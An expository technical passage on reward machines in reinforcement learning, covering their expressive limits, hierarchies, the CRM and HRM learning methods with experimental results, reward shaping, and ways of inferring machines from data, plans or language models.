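Counting is hard for reward machines because their memory is finite. Other goals defeat Markovian rewards with only two environment states. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example modelled on the logical operation "exclusive or". Imagine that an agent passes two doors, $s_0$ and then $s_1$, and can press a button ($a_1$) or leave it alone ($a_2$) at each. It should press exactly one of the two buttons. The acceptable runs have returns

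$$r(s_0,a_1) + \gamma r(s_1,a_2) \quad \text{and} \quad r(s_0,a_2) + \gamma r(s_1,a_1)$$

and the unacceptable ones have returns

$$r(s_0,a_1) + \gamma r(s_1,a_1) \quad \text{and} \quad r(s_0,a_2) + \gamma r(s_1,a_2).$$

The two acceptable runs have the same total return as the two unacceptable ones, because each pair contains all four rewards once. If both acceptable runs had a higher return than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher. So no choice of the four rewards works, whatever the discount factor.

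A reward machine solves this by going to one state if the agent pressed the first button and to another if it didn't, then rewarding the opposite action at the second door. A reward machine can also express another of Abel and colleagues' examples, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, by remembering the direction of the first move. But memory doesn't help with a preference about what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, since two policies that differ only there produce identical histories.

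Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether some Markovian reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often one existed.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives five axioms that a set of preferences must satisfy for a Markovian reward to represent them, if the discount factor may vary from step to step. The fifth allows an earlier step to change how much a later difference matters, but not to reverse which of two continuations is better. The two-button example violates this axiom because pressing the first button reverses which choice is better at the second.

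The goal of making a single policy optimal is much easier to express. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markovian reward. They set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one. Markovian rewards mostly fail this test for three kinds of goal, and reward machines help with these goals to different degrees.

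One kind combines several objectives. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markovian reward can do this only as a weighted sum, which rules out maximising the worst-scoring objective, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold. A reward machine adds memory, but it still gives each history a number and averages those numbers, so it can't express a constraint on an average either. Suppose the agent should make as many deliveries as possible while breaking at most 0.1 decorations per episode on average. Policy A makes 5 deliveries and breaks nothing, while policy B makes 10 and breaks 0.2, so A is better. If half of all episodes are cancelled at random, A averages 2.5 deliveries, and B averages 5 with 0.1 breakages, which the constraint allows, so B is better. Expected reward can't reverse its preference like this, because cancelling half the episodes only halves the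 difference between the two policies' expected rewards.

Risk aversion is another kind, such as preferring a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The usual model applies a curved function to the total return, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markovian reward can reproduce such a curve over all possible histories. A second Markovian reward can only rescale the return and add a constant, neither of which affects the agent's attitude to risk. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned. A reward machine can track that amount if it takes only finitely many values.

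Skalse and Abate call the remaining kind modal, because it concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. No single reward function works in every environment, because the list depends on the environment's transitions. A reward machine could read a "no way back" event, but the labelling function would then have to contain the list.

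### Options, formulas and ordered lists

Three other ways of dividing up a task are easy to confuse with reward machines. An option is a piece of behaviour, consisting of a policy, the states where it can start, and a rule for when it ends. "Go to the coffee machine" is an option. A reward machine specifies what earns reward but contains no policy for reaching the coffee. The two work well together because a learning algorithm can train one option for each transition in the reward machine.

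Linear temporal logic describes histories with operators such as "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "always" ($\Box$). The coffee task is

$$\Diamond(\text{coffee} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{office}) \wedge \Box\,\neg\text{decoration}$$

Software can translate many such formulas into reward machines. But a formula is either true or false of a history, while a reward machine can give different amounts of reward at different times, such as 1,000 for every lap.

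The simplest of the three is a sketch, a list of subgoals in a fixed order. In a Minecraft-like world that Toro Icarte and colleagues borrowed from earlier work, the sketch for making a bridge is "get iron, get wood, use factory". Getting the wood first would also work, and would be quicker on some maps, but the sketch doesn't allow it. Toro Icarte and colleagues' reward machine for this task accepts either order.

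### The cost of flexible order

Allowing the agent to collect items in any order requires extra states. For delivering coffee and mail together, the machine needs four states before the terminal one: nothing collected, coffee only, mail only, and both. If the agent had to collect coffee first, the machine would need only three, because "mail only" could not occur.

If an agent must complete $n$ errands in any order and then visit the office, the machine needs $2^n$ states, one for each set of errands the agent may have completed. No two of these states can be merged. If two sets differ, one contains an errand that the other lacks. An agent that then does everything except that errand will have finished the task in one case but not the other, so the two sets need separate states. A fixed order needs only $n+1$ states. For ten errands, removing the fixed order increases the number of machine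 states from 11 to 1,024, and the product MDP for the office grows from 1,188 pairs to 110,592. The temporal logic formula gets only one clause longer with each errand, so a short formula can require a very large machine.

In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) make some reward machines smaller by letting one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. A call stack records where to resume when the called machine finishes. In their crafting world, the machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and another for leather, in either order, and other tasks can call the same paper machine.

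A hierarchy can need exponentially fewer states than an equivalent flat machine. For example, a bottom machine that waits for event $a$ and then event $b$ needs three states. If each machine above it calls the one below twice in a row, a hierarchy with $h$ levels has $3h$ states. A flat machine for the same task has $2^h + 1$, because it needs separate states for every repetition. At ten levels, the hierarchy has 30 states and the flat machine has 1,025.

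This saving comes from reusing machines, and errands that can be done in any order offer little to reuse. If each of ten errands had its own machine, the top machine would still need 1,024 states to record which ones were done. A designer could split the errands into two groups of five, with 32 states for each group and four at the top, or 68 in total. But this changes the task, because once the agent starts one group, errands from the other don't count until the first group is finished.

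Furelos-Blanco and colleagues don't allow a machine in a hierarchy to call itself, even indirectly. They proved that every such hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, so a hierarchy also adds no expressive power. Retracing a path of any length therefore still requires the unbounded stack of a pushdown reward machine.

The main practical benefit is that the agent can learn each called machine as a separate subtask. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared hand-written hierarchies with the smallest equivalent flat machines on three crafting tasks, in a four-room map with lava to avoid. With the hierarchy, agents learned faster on the two harder tasks and at about the same rate on the simplest one. The advantage was smaller on maps where rewards were easy to find or where no mistake could end the episode.

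## Learning with a reward machine

The simplest way to train an agent on a task with a reward machine is to run an ordinary learning algorithm on the product MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this as their baseline. The coffee task has 216 pairs of position and machine state and 4 actions, so the Q-table has 216 × 4 = 864 entries. The agent updates one entry after each step.

The baseline converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning, but it does not use the machine's structure. It treats the same corridor as two unrelated places depending on whether the agent is carrying coffee, so the agent has to learn to navigate it twice.

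### Counterfactual experience

An agent that knows its reward machine can work out what any step would have meant in a different machine state. This is the idea behind counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). When action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$ and triggers the set of events $\sigma$, CRM creates one experience for every machine state $\bar u$ and gives them all to the learning algorithm. Each experience has the form

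$$(s, \bar u) \;\xrightarrow{\;a\;}\; \bigl(s',\, \delta_u(\bar u, \sigma)\bigr) \quad \text{with reward } \delta_r(\bar u)(s,a,s').$$

Suppose every entry in the coffee table starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent walks from (4,5) into the office without coffee. The baseline learns only that this step earns nothing in $u_0$. CRM also records that the step would have earned 1 in $u_1$, so the entry for moving down from (4,5) with coffee rises to 0.5. If the agent later moves down from (4,6) to (4,5), the entry for that move with coffee rises to 0.225. The agent can therefore learn the way to the office before it has found a coffee machine.

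CRM with a Q-table still converges to an optimal policy. Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires each experience to be a fair sample of what an action does in a given state. A relabelled experience is a fair sample because $s'$ came from $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which doesn't depend on the machine state, and the machine's rules determine the reward and the next machine state.

The guarantee fails if the environment behaves differently in different machine states. If a full cup slowed the robot down, for example, steps without coffee would give the wrong transition probabilities for steps with it. The designer could fix this by adding the cup to the environment state. But CRM would then generate impossible combinations, such as a robot with no cup in the "has coffee" state. The robot would learn nothing useful about carrying coffee from these combinations.

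CRM needs an off-policy algorithm because the agent chooses each action for one machine state but also learns from it for all the others. An older method, hindsight experience replay, also relabels experience, by treating the place the agent reached as its goal. It can generalise to goals the agent has never trained on, which CRM can't do for new reward machines, but it can't handle a goal such as "reach the office without breaking a decoration".

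In Toro Icarte and colleagues' first version of the idea, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), each machine state has its own Q-function. When the Q-values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as input. The two performed about equally well in one test, but CRM needed three layers of 1,024 units to match QRM's networks, which had six layers of 64 units. CRM is much easier to add to existing algorithms.

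QRM's networks aren't independent, even though they look like modules. The value of getting coffee in $u_0$ includes the value of delivering it in $u_1$, so moving the office changes what both networks have to learn.

### One option for each edge

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) separates the stages further by training one option for each pair of connected machine states. The machine for delivering both coffee and mail has nine such pairs, of which five connect different states and four are self-loops, connecting a state to itself. Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options for self-loops in their experiments, along with those that lead to broken decorations.

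An option for moving from $u$ to $u_t$ can start anywhere while the machine is in $u$, and it ends when the machine leaves $u$ or the episode ends. During training, the option receives the machine's usual reward plus a bonus for reaching $u_t$. The designer can also add a penalty for reaching some other machine state, but the experiments used a bonus of 1 and no penalty. Each step the agent takes updates all the options, just as CRM updates all the machine states.

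A higher-level policy chooses the next option. At the start of the combined task, it can send the agent for coffee or for mail, depending on which is closer. If an option runs for $k$ steps and ends in $s'$ with the machine in $u'$, the target for that choice is

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k \max_{u''} Q(s',u',u'')$$

The last term is the discounted value of the best option available next. A single update can therefore carry value back across a whole stage of the task, whereas an ordinary Q-learning update carries it back by one cell.

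### Shaping the reward automatically

A third method changes the reward itself. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a particular kind of extra reward never changes which policies are optimal. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and uses the reward

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the reward machine. They treat the machine as a tiny MDP in which the agent can make any event happen at will, and run value iteration on it. In the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of $u_1$ is 1, because the office event immediately pays 1. The value of $u_0$ is 0.9, because the coffee event pays nothing and leads to $u_1$. The potential is the negative of the value, so $\Phi(u_0) = -0.9$ and $\Phi(u_1) = -1$, while every terminal state has potential 0. The new rewards are:

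| Step | Original reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in $u_0$ (no coffee) | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Get coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay in $u_1$ (has coffee) | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deliver coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

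The agent now earns slightly more per step once it has coffee, which encourages it to get some. But it also earns a large bonus for breaking a decoration.

The bonus doesn't change the optimal policy, because the added rewards always come to the same discounted total of 0.9. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9 at once, and one that wanders without coffee forever gets 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. The four-step delivery earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 × 2 = 1.629, which is 0.9 more than the 0.729 it earned without the bonus. Early in training, however, the agent hasn't learned about later rewards, so it compares only the 0.9 for hitting a decoration with the 0.09 for a safe step.

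Giving broken decorations a worse potential would remove the bonus, but the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential. Reversing the sign of the potentials would turn the bonus into a penalty of 0.9 or 1. But the agent would then be penalized 0.1 per step when it has coffee and 0.09 when it doesn't, which would discourage it from getting coffee.

### How the methods compared

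Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments ranged from small grids to a simulated robot. In the office, the agent switched between the four tasks after each episode. CRM quickly learned to do all of them optimally, far ahead of the baseline. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. When the agent had to learn only the combined coffee and mail task, CRM's lead over the baseline was smaller. One would expect this, since relabelled steps also teach the agent about its other tasks.

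The Minecraft-like world has ten tasks, such as making a bridge or an axe, each requiring two to five subgoals. Over ten random maps with six runs on each, the methods ranked much as they had in the office, but the gaps between them were far larger. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe Q-learning alone as hopeless here because rewards were so rare.

In the water world, the agent steers a ball around a box of moving coloured balls and must touch certain colours in order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a neural network replaced the table. The experiments covered ten random maps, with only two runs on each. CRM performed best both on ten tasks together and on a single hard task in which touching the wrong colour meant failure.

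Shaping helped CRM and the baseline in both grid worlds but generally made HRM worse there, and Toro Icarte and colleagues aren't certain why. In the multitask water world, it made every method worse.

The last two tasks used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, and each result is an average over 20 runs. The underlying algorithm was DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions. In the first task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run as many laps as it could between two points. By the end of training, it completed about 9 laps with CRM and about 6 with HRM. With CRM, it learned to slow down before each turning point, whereas with HRM it ran through the point at full speed and had to brake afterwards. DDPG alone was no better than random even after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

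The second task was designed to be hard for CRM. The robot had to pass four points in order and then reach a fifth, where it got its only positive reward. Relabelling helps when an agent happens to reach the goal of one stage while pursuing another, but here an untrained robot never got near the end. HRM's options earned a bonus at every point, and the robot learned to finish in under 90 steps. With CRM, it finished in 120 steps in some runs, but not reliably.

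The extra learning takes computing time. CRM makes one update per machine state after every step, and HRM makes one per option. With several tasks, both methods do this for all the tasks at once. The average running times without shaping were:

| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
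| Minecraft-like world, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, chain of points | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

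For a physical robot, taking fewer steps is worth a few extra seconds of computation. The case for CRM is weaker in a fast simulator, because the baseline could take almost five times as many steps as CRM in the same time on the single office task. But more steps don't always help, as the 30-million-step run showed.

### The nearest coffee machine

HRM's weakness in the office comes from how it trains its options. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 9 steps from the office, while another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. Using the second machine takes 9 steps in total instead of 12. But the coffee option gets its bonus on reaching either machine, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted bonus is 0.81 for the nearer machine and 0.66 for the farther one. So the option learns to go to the nearer machine. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it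 has only one option for getting coffee.

CRM gives no bonus for getting coffee. Its target for stepping onto a coffee machine is the discounted value of being there with coffee, which reflects the distance still to go. From the agent's starting point, the route through the nearer machine is worth $0.9^{11} = 0.31$ and the route through the other $0.9^8 = 0.43$, so CRM learns the shorter route.

How far HRM falls short of the optimal policy depends on the measure. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a task that takes 100 steps with the optimal policy and 104 with HRM. HRM achieves 96% of the optimum in reward per step, but only 66% in discounted return with $\gamma = 0.9$.

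Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) describes this problem in general terms. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all policies that fit a given hierarchy of subtasks. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. HRM aims for recursive optimality, which is weaker.

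Dietterich's example is a robot that has to get from the left room to a goal in the right room, with a penalty of 1 for each move. The rooms are joined by two doors, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. A subtask for leaving the left room sends the robot through whichever door is closer, so from some cells it takes the lower door when the upper one would be better overall. The hierarchy allows the better route, since leaving by the upper door also completes the subtask. The robot makes the wrong choice because the subtask's reward treats both doors as equally good.

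If the designer adds a reward of −2 for leaving by the upper door and −6 for leaving by the lower one, the recursively optimal policy becomes optimal overall. But the designer has to know these values in advance. An earlier method by Dean and Lin starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, updates the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, though it isn't always faster than solving the undivided problem. Dietterich usually gave 0 for the desired exits and a large penalty, such as −100, for the others.

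Badly chosen subtask endings can cause a detour, or even keep the robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells a door is closer than the goal, so the robot ends the subtask sooner by going back to the left room. The left room's subtask then sends it to the right room again, and the cycle repeats.

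Dietterich accepted recursive optimality because it lets an agent learn a subtask without knowing what comes next, and then reuse it elsewhere. In MAXQ, the value of choosing subtask $a$ within task $i$ is a sum of two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the expected reward during subtask $a$, and the completion function $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected reward for finishing task $i$ afterwards. Suppose a taxi is one move away from its passenger. The move and the pickup give a total reward of −2, which is $V$. The drive and drop-off then give −8 and +20, so $C$ is 12 and the whole task is worth −2 + 12 = 10. If the passenger wants to go somewhere else, only $C$ changes.

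The same trade-off applies to getting coffee. An option that always goes to the nearest machine still works as designed if the office moves, but it may make the agent's full route longer than necessary. An option that takes the best route to the office has to change when the office moves. CRM finds the optimal route because it doesn't treat the stages as independent.

### When splitting a task saves data

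The experiments show that splitting a task can help, but not which tasks will benefit. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that splitting the task saves data when the environment consists of small parts that repeat. They divide the states into regions and treat each region as a small MDP that ends when the agent leaves. Two regions are equivalent if their states and exits can be matched one to one so that the transition probabilities and rewards are the same.

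Their result concerns regret, the total reward an agent loses over $T$ episodes compared with an optimal policy. If $M$ is the largest number of states in a region, counting its exits, and $K$ is the number of different kinds of region, knowing the structure improves the bound on regret from

$$\tilde O\bigl(H^{3/2}\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T}\bigr) \quad \text{to} \quad \tilde O\bigl(H^{3/2}\,M\sqrt{K\,|A|\,T}\bigr)$$

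where $H$ is the episode length and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The only difference is that $M\sqrt{K}$ replaces the number of states $|S|$.

Consider a building with 100 identical rooms, each with 16 cells and 4 exits. There are 1,600 states, but $M$ is 20 and $K$ is 1, so the bound is 80 times smaller. If all the rooms were different, $K$ would be 100 and $M\sqrt{K}$ would be 200. The bound would still be 8 times smaller, because the agent would know that no action can take it beyond the current room and its exits. These are ratios between upper bounds, so the actual saving could be larger or smaller.

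The agent must know from the start how to divide the environment and which regions are equivalent. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) notes that the algorithm behind this bound doesn't learn a hierarchical policy. The agent needs less data because it pools what it learns about similar regions.

A reward machine doesn't usually provide this kind of repetition. The coffee task has two stages on the same map, but one ends at a coffee machine and the other at the office, so they aren't equivalent. Treating them as two regions would reduce the bound by only about a quarter. The stages share the layout of the building, and CRM already exploits that by learning about both stages from each step. Hierarchies of reward machines come closer to meeting Wen and colleagues' condition when several tasks call the same reward machine.

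Wen and colleagues also studied when an agent can plan well with options. Their method assigns a value to each exit of a region, computes the best option for those values, and repeats this for several sets of values. It then plans a route using the resulting options. To cover every possible set of values to within $\epsilon$, it may need about $(H/\epsilon)^n$ options for a region with $n$ exits, which is practical only if $n$ is very small. However, if every deterministic policy always reaches the same exit from a given starting state, as in the original office, one option per exit is enough to plan optimally.

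This suggests repairing HRM in the office by training a separate option for each coffee machine. The higher-level policy could then compare the 12-step route with the 9-step one. HRM is harder to repair in the lap task, because each speed at which the agent crosses the line counts as a different exit, and there are infinitely many speeds.

Much can depend on the choice of hierarchy. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs tasks containing a stretch that the hierarchy lets the agent cross without planning. Without the hierarchy, regret grows exponentially with the length of that stretch. But the paper also describes tasks that fit the hierarchy and in which a hierarchical agent still loses reward in proportion to the episode length. Many algorithms look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, to use as subgoals. According to the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*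 (2025), researchers still don't generally understand how much these subgoals contribute to reward or faster planning.

### Reward machines and learned memory

A reward machine gives the agent a memory that someone designed for the task. The usual alternative is to let a neural network learn what to remember, either by showing it many recent observations at once or by using a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step.

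Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, tried the first alternative in a larger version of the office, where the agent had to visit three places in order. QRM with tables learned the task perfectly. On a continuous version of the map, QRM with neural networks did well but not perfectly, while an ordinary deep Q-network that saw the last 100 states did worse. Those 100 states should have contained everything the network needed, so the difficulty was in learning to use them. But QRM has two advantages, the machine's memory and the relabelled experience, and the comparison doesn't separate them. An agent trained on the product MDP without relabelling would have shown how much the memory alone helped.

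Dewidar and Umili (2025) compared agents that use recurrent networks with one that learns its own reward machine from experience in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*. The agents had to visit items on a grid, sometimes in a fixed order, and saw either their coordinates or an image. The agent with the learned machine generally did better over five runs per task, especially when it also had to avoid certain items. Dewidar and Umili think this is because breaking an avoidance rule immediately produces a negative reward, which makes the rule easy to learn. However, they gave their method the correct number of event types, which a designer often wouldn't know.

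More recent evidence favours learned memory. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) trains one network to predict, from the history so far, whether the agent will complete the task. A second network chooses actions using the current state and the first network's internal features. On temporal logic tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, this method outperformed methods that rely on a finite-state machine, including CyclER, which rewards the agent for progress through the machine. It also performed well on a task that requires as many $b$s as $a$s, for which no finite machine is large enough. The best predictor used Mamba, a newer network design for long sequences, and beat a Transformer and an older type of recurrent network.

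Brozovich and colleagues proved that the predictor's features can replace the machine state if its predictions are accurate and different machine states give clearly different chances of success. The second condition can fail early in training. If the agent never delivers any coffee, its chance of success is about zero with or without a cup, so learning to predict success doesn't train the network to remember whether the agent has one. A reward machine distinguishes the two cases from the first step.

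A reward machine records only what the reward depends on. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) gives an example in which the agent must find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a reward machine with a single state describes the reward exactly. That machine doesn't record which cells are safe, and the agent can't see which ones are.

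The quality of the learned memory mattered a great deal in this task. Without a bonus for visiting new places, none of the six network types succeeded more than 20% of the time. With the bonus, the success rate of a GRU, a standard recurrent network, rose only from 14% to 18%, while that of GatedDeltaNet, a newer design, rose from 17% to 63%. The success rate of a network with no memory fell from 6% to zero.

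## Where reward machines and their event labels come from

CRM and the other methods for learning with a reward machine need someone to write the machine and a labelling function first. The designer of the coffee task has to know that coffee must come before the office, and has to supply code or a sensor that detects when the agent reaches either one. Most early research on automating these steps tried to learn the machine and assumed the labels were given.

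### Searching for the smallest machine

Suppose the agent can detect the coffee and office events and observes its rewards, but isn't given the rule that determines them. In one episode, it walks into the office and gets a reward of 0. In another, it reaches the coffee machine and then the office, gets a reward of 1, and the episode ends. A machine with one state can't fit both episodes, because it would have to give both 0 and 1 for the office event. Two states are enough if the coffee event moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$.

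Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2020) automated this reasoning in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, JIRP, builds a logical formula that can be satisfied exactly when some machine with $n$ states reproduces these rewards. The formula has a true-or-false variable for each possible transition, such as "the coffee event moves the machine from state 1 to state 2". Its constraints require exactly one next state for each state and set of events, and require the machine's rewards to match the recorded ones. A program called a SAT solver then either finds values that satisfy the formula or proves that there are none. JIRP starts with $n=1$ and adds a state after each failure, so the first machine it finds is the smallest.

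JIRP alternates this search with policy learning. The agent starts with a one-state machine and trains as if it were correct. When the rewards in an episode contradict the machine, JIRP adds that episode to a list of counterexamples, finds the smallest machine consistent with all of them, and resets the agent's Q-values. Each counterexample permanently rules out the machine that failed on it, and there are only finitely many machines of a given size. With enough exploration, JIRP therefore eventually settles on a machine that predicts the rewards correctly.

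Preferring small machines also guards against memorisation, because a machine with a separate state for every recorded history could reproduce all past rewards without predicting any new ones.

However, a larger machine is sometimes more useful than the smallest one. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, gives an example in which pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. One machine state is enough to describe this reward, but an agent with no other memory can't tell which room it has already checked. The paper's method instead looks for a machine whose states help predict what the agent will observe next, and the designer sets a maximum number of states. Toro Icarte and colleagues developed the method further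 in 2023.

### Why several machines fit the same data

The two coffee episodes above are consistent with four two-state machines. Visiting the office without coffee could leave the machine in $u_0$ or move it to $u_1$, and getting coffee a second time could leave it in $u_1$ or return it to $u_0$. More experience would settle both questions. For example, the agent could visit the office twice without coffee and see whether it gets a reward the second time.

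Some differences between tasks never show up in an agent's experience. Parac and colleagues describe a building where the only route to the office passes through the coffee machine's location. Every successful episode therefore includes getting coffee, so the smallest reward machine that fits has a single rule, "reach the office". That rule is correct only for the original layout. If someone opens a second door, the agent will walk straight to the office without coffee.

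One remedy is to generate negative examples, which are event sequences that the candidate machine would accept but the environment can't produce. Parac and colleagues note that someone then has to choose the length of these sequences, and that the right length depends on the task.

### Noisy rewards

JIRP also requires identical event sequences to earn identical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), which expands a 2022 conference paper, drops this requirement. In its mining example, the agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum, and sells the metal at a market where prices vary. The same sequence might earn 0.95 one day and 1 the next, so no ordinary reward machine fits both episodes. In other cases an ordinary machine does fit, but only with extra states to account for random variation.

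A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a number. For learning a policy, only the averages matter, because two machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policy. Corazza and colleagues assume that the agent knows a bound $\epsilon$ on the noise, and they replace JIRP's requirement of an exact match with

$$|o_{u,\sigma} - r| \le \epsilon$$

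where $o_{u,\sigma}$ is the machine's average reward for events $\sigma$ in state $u$, and $r$ is any reward the agent observed there. When an episode violates this condition, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages. It searches for a new structure only if that fails.

The noise must not hide real differences between the outcomes' average rewards. Suppose one outcome gives rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives rewards between 0 and 1. The noise bound is then 0.5, so every reward from both outcomes is consistent with a single average of 0.5. The algorithm could merge the two outcomes, although their true averages are 0.15 and 0.5.

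Over ten runs on the mining task, the new algorithm reached an optimal policy faster than a baseline that replayed each counterexample 20 times to average out the noise. JIRP ran out of time as it tried ever larger machines. In a farming task where the same sequence of events rarely occurred twice, the baseline stalled because it needed repeats. When Corazza and colleagues removed the noise, all three methods did equally well.

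### Inferring the task from an expert

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn the reward machine and the labels together by observing an expert, without seeing any rewards or events. If an expert in the office goes left from (4,6) at first but down from the same cell after visiting the coffee machine, the two histories must have led to different states of the reward machine. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for a SAT solver, which has to find both a reward machine and a way of sorting the cells into classes, such as "pick-up point" and "everything else".

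Short histories leave many possible combinations of reward machine and labels. In a 4 × 4 warehouse where the expert collected items, dropped them off and avoided a danger zone, more than 150,000 combinations fitted the expert's behaviour over histories of up to three steps. With all histories of up to nine steps, only 12 remained, and these differed only in the names of their states and labels.

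Shehab and colleagues proved that histories longer than $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps add no information, where $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of machine states allowed. For 16 cells and four machine states, that is 256 steps. The number of histories grows exponentially with length, so storing them all quickly becomes impossible, and the method instead chooses which ones to ask the expert about. It looks for pairs of histories for which half the remaining candidate machines predict the same machine state and half predict different ones. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, this rules out the half that predicted the same state.

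The method used 100 sampled candidates to choose its questions and found the right answer in all 15 warehouse trials by depth 12. With random questions, it had made no useful progress by depth 20. On a task of patrolling four rooms, selective questioning cut the memory for constraints from 24.76 to 0.147 gigabytes and roughly halved the running time.

These results cover 16 cells and assume exact knowledge of how likely the expert was to take each action after each history. A real observer would have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of demonstrations. The solver also doesn't explain what the labels mean. It may find that a cell matters to the task, but a person has to work out that the cell is the pick-up point.

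### Deriving the machine from plans

If a designer can describe what each action requires and achieves, a planner can generate the reward machine. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses a crafting world where the agent can build an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. A partial-order plan lists the necessary steps and only the necessary ordering constraints. For the iron bridge, the agent must get both materials before using the factory, but it can get them in either order.

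Earlier work built a reward machine from a single partial-order plan. If that plan is for an iron bridge, the agent gets no reward for building a rope bridge, even if grass and a toolshed are right beside it. A maximally permissive machine combines all the partial-order plans for the goal, so here it allows four sequences of steps instead of two.

Varricchione and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for this permissive machine obtains at least as much reward as an optimal policy for a machine based on any single plan. The policy is also optimal for the original task if the planner's description captures everything in the environment that is relevant to the goal. In experiments on three crafting tasks, agents with the permissive machine obtained more reward than agents with single-plan machines. However, the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of planning actions.

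This approach needs no trial and error to find the machine, and the machine is correct if the description is. But if the description omits an action, the machine will omit any route to the goal that uses it. For example, if the designer forgets that the agent can build bridges at toolsheds, the agent will never get credit for building one there.

### Machines written by language models

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) replaced the designer with a foundation model. They gave GPT-4o a description and an image of each task, and it wrote the reward machine, Python code for the labelling function, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second copy of the model criticised each draft, and the first revised it over several rounds. A person could also act as the critic.

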